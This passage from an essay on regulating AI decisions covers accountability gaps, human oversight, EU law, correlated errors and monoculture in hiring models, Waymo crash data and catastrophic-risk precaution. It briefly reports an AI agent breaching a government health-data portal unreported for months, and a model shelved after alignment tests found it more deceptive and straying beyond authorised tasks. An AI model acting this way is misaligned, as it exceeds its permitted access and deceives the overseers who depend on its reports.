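The Arkansas benefits case, which Krieger mentions in connection with Woods's work on deference, is an example of an accountability gap. Nurses used to assess disabled people at home and decide how many hours of care each should get. From 2016 nurses still made the visits, but an algorithm calculated the hours from the assessment answers. Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

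Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. In 2018, a state judge ordered the agency to stop using the system because the agency had not followed the required procedure for adopting it.

Woods could draw some support from this, because lawyers found a specific error in the code and could hardly have found one as precise in a nurse's intuition. But they found it only by suing, after people had already lost care. Academics had designed the method, a vendor had installed the software, and the agency relied on it, so no single person could explain the whole decision to Dobbs.

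Contracts can widen such gaps. Charlotte Tschider argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) that developers use contracts to limit their liability to the businesses that license their products. An injured person may then face a business that did not build the system and cannot explain it. Tschider would shift liability towards the people "outside the loop" who chose the data, design and tests.

A different gap appeared in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Comparing outcomes would show little damage. The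 accountability problem was that the government could not investigate or respond for three months. Pasquale's fourth law would have required the agent to identify its owner, but that identification would not have obliged the owner to report the breach.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue more broadly that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another. They say courts, universities and the press cannot stay legitimate without the cooperation and open disagreement that AI displaces. If they are right, automated decisions could each pass Woods's test and together weaken the institution that made them. But this prediction about cumulative effects is much harder to test than a claim about error rates.

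Caputo (2026) argues, on the contrary, that AI can make government agencies easier to scrutinise. An auditor could, for example, run an agency's software on thousands of invented cases and see how it treats them, which would be impossible with thousands of caseworkers. Arkansas's system could in principle have been tested this way, but nobody outside the agency had the access to do it until a court case began.

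### The human in the loop

Many laws try to close these gaps by putting a person in charge of the machine. For some settings, Woods ranks this combination below both the machine alone and the human alone. He cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky. In 2011 the state required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose.

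The study supports Woods's point that a good prediction achieves little if judges ignore it, but not his full ranking. Stevenson compared judges before and after they had the scores, and no Kentucky court let the algorithm decide alone. Judges also did not clearly do worse with the scores, because they released more people, though this led to more missed court dates and crime.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone ran a better test by pooling 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but better than people alone. This suggests that when the AI is the stronger partner, AI alone does best, the combination comes second and people alone do worst. The 46 physicians whose accuracy rose with a language model's help also fit this pattern. Woods's order may still hold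 for tasks such as supervising a half-automated car, where a person must suddenly take over after doing nothing for a long time.

An override may also serve a goal that the algorithm does not take into account. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in Virginia sentencing, where youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending. Judges often departed from the scores to be lenient with young defendants. Many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, though this leniency looks like a mistake if the only goal is to prevent crime. Pasquale has this kind of conflict between goals in mind.

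Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price take a middle position in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who think in these terms expect pairing a human with a machine to combine their strengths, but it may combine their weaknesses instead, especially if the human is rushed or poorly trained, or has no real power to intervene.

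They would therefore regulate the combined system and have lawmakers say what the human should do. They list nine roles. A person may correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected or take responsibility. The person may also serve as a sign of human control, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help people deal with the system. Woods's ranking measures mainly the first two. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy could still be worth having for another reason, but the law should then give the reviewer the time, information and authority the role needs.

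Taking responsibility is the role most open to abuse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators faulted her inattention, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that comes from relying on automation.

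### What European law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in writing these ideas into law. Article 22 of its data protection regulation, in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific legislation. Even under the consent and contract exceptions, they can demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a firm cannot always escape the rule by adding a human at the end. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, whereas Loomis had no comparable right. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's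 interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lobel objects that the Act gives no method for comparing a system's risks with those of the human process it replaces. Article 14 also does not require proof that the overseer improves decisions.

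The new Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it happens. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This is a stricter standard in the report's sense where a human doing the same job, such as a doctor, would be liable only for negligence. It can be justified on practical grounds, without any fear of machines, because the manufacturer knows far more about the product than the injured person does.

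The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or a wrongly refused benefit as such, so it would not by itself compensate a rejected job applicant or someone who lost hours of care. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

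## Correlated errors, harm at scale and the case for precaution

Rules on explanation and liability determine who must answer for a machine's errors, but they do not settle whether a lower error rate makes the machine the better choice, as the comparative test assumes. Two systems with the same average error rate can differ in whether their errors occur separately or together. Errors tend to occur together when many decisions depend on the same model, data or software. Woods concedes that a bad algorithm does more damage at scale than a bad official, but he does not say how to weigh that damage against a lower average error rate. Most of the researchers who study shared models were writing about hiring, not responding to Woods.

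### When the better average is the worse choice

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year. Its officials err independently in 5 percent of them, so they make about 500 errors a year, and in 19 years out of 20 the total is between about 457 and 543. A model would err in only 2 percent of cases in a normal year, but each year it has a 2 percent chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong.

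| | Chance | Officials' errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 98% | 500 | 200 |
| Year with a fault | 2% | 500 | 10,000 |
| Average | | 500 | 396 |

The model averages fewer errors a year than the officials (0.98 × 200 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 396, against 500), and it makes fewer in 49 years out of 50. If each error in the mass failure does *k* times as much harm as an isolated one, the model's expected annual harm is equivalent to 196 + 200 × *k* isolated errors, which exceeds the officials' 500 when *k* is above 1.52.

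Errors can do more harm when they happen together, because the people who would correct them run out of time. An appeals office that corrects a few hundred wrongful refusals a year cannot correct 10,000. A similar overload occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request to remote staff for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked the road.

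How quickly the agency's staff notice the fault matters just as much. If they catch it after 1,000 cases and fix it, the model averages about 220 errors. An error made during the fault would then have to do about 15 times as much harm as an isolated one for the officials to be the better choice. The case against the model is therefore strongest where a failure is hard to notice or reverse.

The agency would also struggle to learn the size of the risk. It could detect a 2 percent error rate from a few months of records. But to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of a total failure is below 2 percent, it would need about 150 years without such a failure. Tests under unusual conditions can replace some of that experience, but engineers can test only the conditions they think of.

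Ordinary test scores can also mislead because they don't measure whether a model is right consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. A regulator who saw only the single-try scores would overestimate the models' reliability.

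### When every employer uses the same tool

A shared tool can also concentrate harm on the same people. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good applicants. If they decide independently, one good applicant in a thousand is rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share one tool, one in ten is rejected by all three. Each employer's error rate is 10 percent in both cases, so auditing each employer separately would miss the difference.

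Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled this "algorithmic monoculture" mathematically in 2021. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, using either their own assessment or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, so a firm that applied Woods's test correctly would choose it. But if both use it, their combined hires can be weaker than if both had used their own assessments, because independent assessments contain more information in total.

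In 2022 Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman added the moral argument that one arbitrary rejection is not usually a serious wrong, but becomes one when the same algorithm shuts a person out of many opportunities. The same year, Rishi Bommasani, Creel and three co-authors showed that systems with shared components can fail the same people even when the systems are not identical.

Language models from different companies also make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, they did so about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even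 when they came from different companies. An employer that switches suppliers may therefore gain less independence than it expects, and choosing more accurate models may not help.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20 percent got none. But when each firm filled a single job, applicants who found work did better under one shared model, because the favoured ones received several offers and could take the job they liked most. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people who could send out many applications.

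Real hiring records show a smaller effect. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score applicants on how they play online games. On average the algorithms rejected 41.8 percent of applications. At that rate, if decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10 percent were. Among people who applied to ten, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, which is also more than independent decisions would produce.

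The researchers ran the same calculation on Kline, Rose and Walters's fictitious applications to 108 large firms and found that the share rejected everywhere matched chance. This is the closest thing to a human benchmark, although some of those firms probably used algorithms too. The pymetrics data show correlated decisions, but not necessarily correlated errors, because nobody checked whether the games predict good work. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant was accepted by at least 52. But an applicant would still need about 25 applications, instead of 10, to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent.

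*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten families of language models released since 2025. Each model chose between two candidates for a job. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate. If the models chose at random, about 1 percent of candidates would be excluded. The raw models excluded 5.6 percent. After post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, they excluded 17.3 percent.

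Most of the increase came from agreement about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. Shared bias accounted for a smaller part and mainly affected older people. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 percent of the older candidates and 14.5 percent of the younger ones.

### A reply to the critics of shared models

Raghavan, who helped start this line of research, has since defended shared models against much of the criticism. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the three-employer example is circular. In it, employers can hire everyone who passes, so there are more jobs when they decide independently. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out whether employers share a model or decide independently.

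Their own example has three candidates and two firms, which hire one after the other. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate is not hired in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate is not hired in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance is one third in both cases. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because its ranking directly determines who gets hired.

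They take the loss of independent information more seriously. Firms could recover it by combining several algorithms into one, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare."

This reply works for jobs, where rejecting one applicant leaves the place open for another, but it works less well where places are not scarce. A patient who sees three doctors relying on the same diagnostic tool gets the same opinion from each, and if that opinion misses a diagnosis, no other patient gains. Benefit claims and bail decisions are similar. In those settings, a regulator applying the comparative test would need to consider both how often the tool errs and how many other decision-makers already use it.

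### Driverless cars as the test case

Woods took his main driving statistics from Tesla, which reported one accident or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. The figure for all American driving was one crash per 492,000 miles, so Woods concluded that cars using Autopilot crashed about one-seventh as often. He admitted in a footnote that the most accurate comparison would be with a new car of similar value and performance, but said he lacked the statistics.

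The same Tesla report included a closer comparison, with Tesla's own cars when Autopilot was off. They had one such event per 1.92 million miles, which reduces Autopilot's advantage from seven times to 1.7 times. Road type may explain some of the remaining advantage, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. A human also supervises Autopilot, so the figures measure the combination of person and machine that Woods elsewhere ranks last.

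Waymo's record is much better evidence because nobody sits at the wheel. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's finding that, over 271 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, did its own study of roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Woods's leading example is therefore stronger now than when he wrote.

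Waymo's advantage varies by city. In the institute's results, its crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three in 271 million miles.

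On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them had entered the same construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard" and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries.

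By Woods's account this looks like robophobia, since no state bans human drivers from its freeways after a few of them drive into a closure. But one person's mistake is little evidence about other drivers, whereas Waymo's cars run the same software, so a mistake by several of them is evidence about the whole fleet. California also let the cars keep driving on city streets. Most of the favourable evidence comes from those streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

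Still, at Waymo's own rates, the ban would lead to about three more injury crashes for every million miles that passengers travel with human drivers instead. Nobody yet knows whether those rates hold on freeways, which is a reason to end the ban once Waymo shows it has fixed the fault.

### Harms with no human baseline

People who worry about advanced AI object that the comparative test only works if there is a human to compare the system with, and some systems would do things no person could. For example, a regulator would have no human error rate to compare with that of software that could break into thousands of computer networks within hours.

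Learning by deployment may also do too much harm. Woods's case for releasing a car before it is as safe as human drivers assumes that society will survive its mistakes and can learn from them. A system with a 1 percent chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe has about a 40 percent chance of causing one within 50 years, and no later improvement could make up for the damage.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt develops part of this case in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), whose title refers to rare events with extreme consequences. He argues that companies have little reason to prevent harms that spread across society, because they do not bear the cost. He also thinks proposals such as the EU's AI Act concentrate on immediate risks. Kolt wants regulators to prepare for unlikely disasters, as public health agencies try to do for pandemics.

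In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil, another law professor, proposes strict liability for harms that arise from AI's distinctive dangers, so that victims need not prove carelessness. He recognises that ordinary damages deter too little when the potential harm is largest, because a company can lose only what it owns. If a company worth $1 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, and he would require developers to carry insurance.

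Woods could reply that his question, "What is the alternative?", applies here too, and that the alternative is no system or a later one. That is true, but the test was attractive because a regulator could count two sets of errors. It is much less attractive here because neither side can measure the probability it cares about.

The same ignorance weakens the case for precaution. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because banning a technology also carries risks, such as deaths from diseases it might have helped cure. He still accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The case for precaution therefore depends largely on whether a particular AI system poses such a risk or an ordinary one that regulators can measure.

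### Precaution in practice

In September 2026, OpenAI took a voluntary precaution by shelving the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI judged the model against its own standards rather than a human worker's record. The delay was short, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

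The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and it would pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, the bill's supporters could not rely on the argument from missing baselines alone, because many of the tasks existing systems do can be compared with human performance. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which fits that argument more closely.

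### Aviation, quick fixes and the cost of waiting

Woods's best precedent for accepting new risks is aviation. In "fly-by-wire" aircraft, computers carry out the pilot's commands. Before these aircraft became common, pilots warned that automation would bring its own dangers. Woods says they were right, and that complacent pilots may have caused some of the largest recent accidents. But he argues that the gains in safety far outweigh these losses, and that removing the automation would be irresponsible.

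The precedent supports both automation and precaution. Regulators had to certify these aircraft before airlines could fly them, and required catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable. Airbus also planned for correlated errors. Its A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer, with different hardware and software from separate teams, so one bug is unlikely to disable them all.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much harm a fault shared across a fleet can cause. Its flight-control software could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the model worldwide, although most of the aircraft had flown without an accident.

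Woods also points out that people can edit a machine after a mistake, but not a judge. One update can correct every copy, while retraining thousands of officials takes years. This advantage explains why early detection made so much difference in the worked example. But updates can spread faults as quickly as repairs. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it in just over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Companies can limit this danger by releasing updates in stages, but this leaves known faults in place for longer.

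A broader reply is that lawmakers are poor judges of which risks deserve precaution. Dickinson (2026) calls his article *Law Proofing the Future* "a defense of doing less". He describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it, and then regulate it. He argues that legislators cannot predict how the technology will develop, that large companies tend to shape the rules to suit themselves, and that agencies then find outdated rules hard to change. He would rely mainly on general law, such as the rules on injury, contract, fraud and crime, and let judges adapt it case by case.

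Dickinson's warning about large companies applies to Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing scheme, because established firms can afford license applications that small rivals cannot. The warning has less force if the rules start with the biggest developers, as Malgieri and Pasquale suggest. Dickinson's preference for general law is compatible with part of Weil's proposal, since common-law courts have long imposed strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, whether or not anyone was careless. But courts usually act only after harm has occurred, and they can make a company pay only what it or its insurer has. General law therefore suits a car crash or a wrongful rejection better than a disaster that nobody could reverse or afford to compensate.
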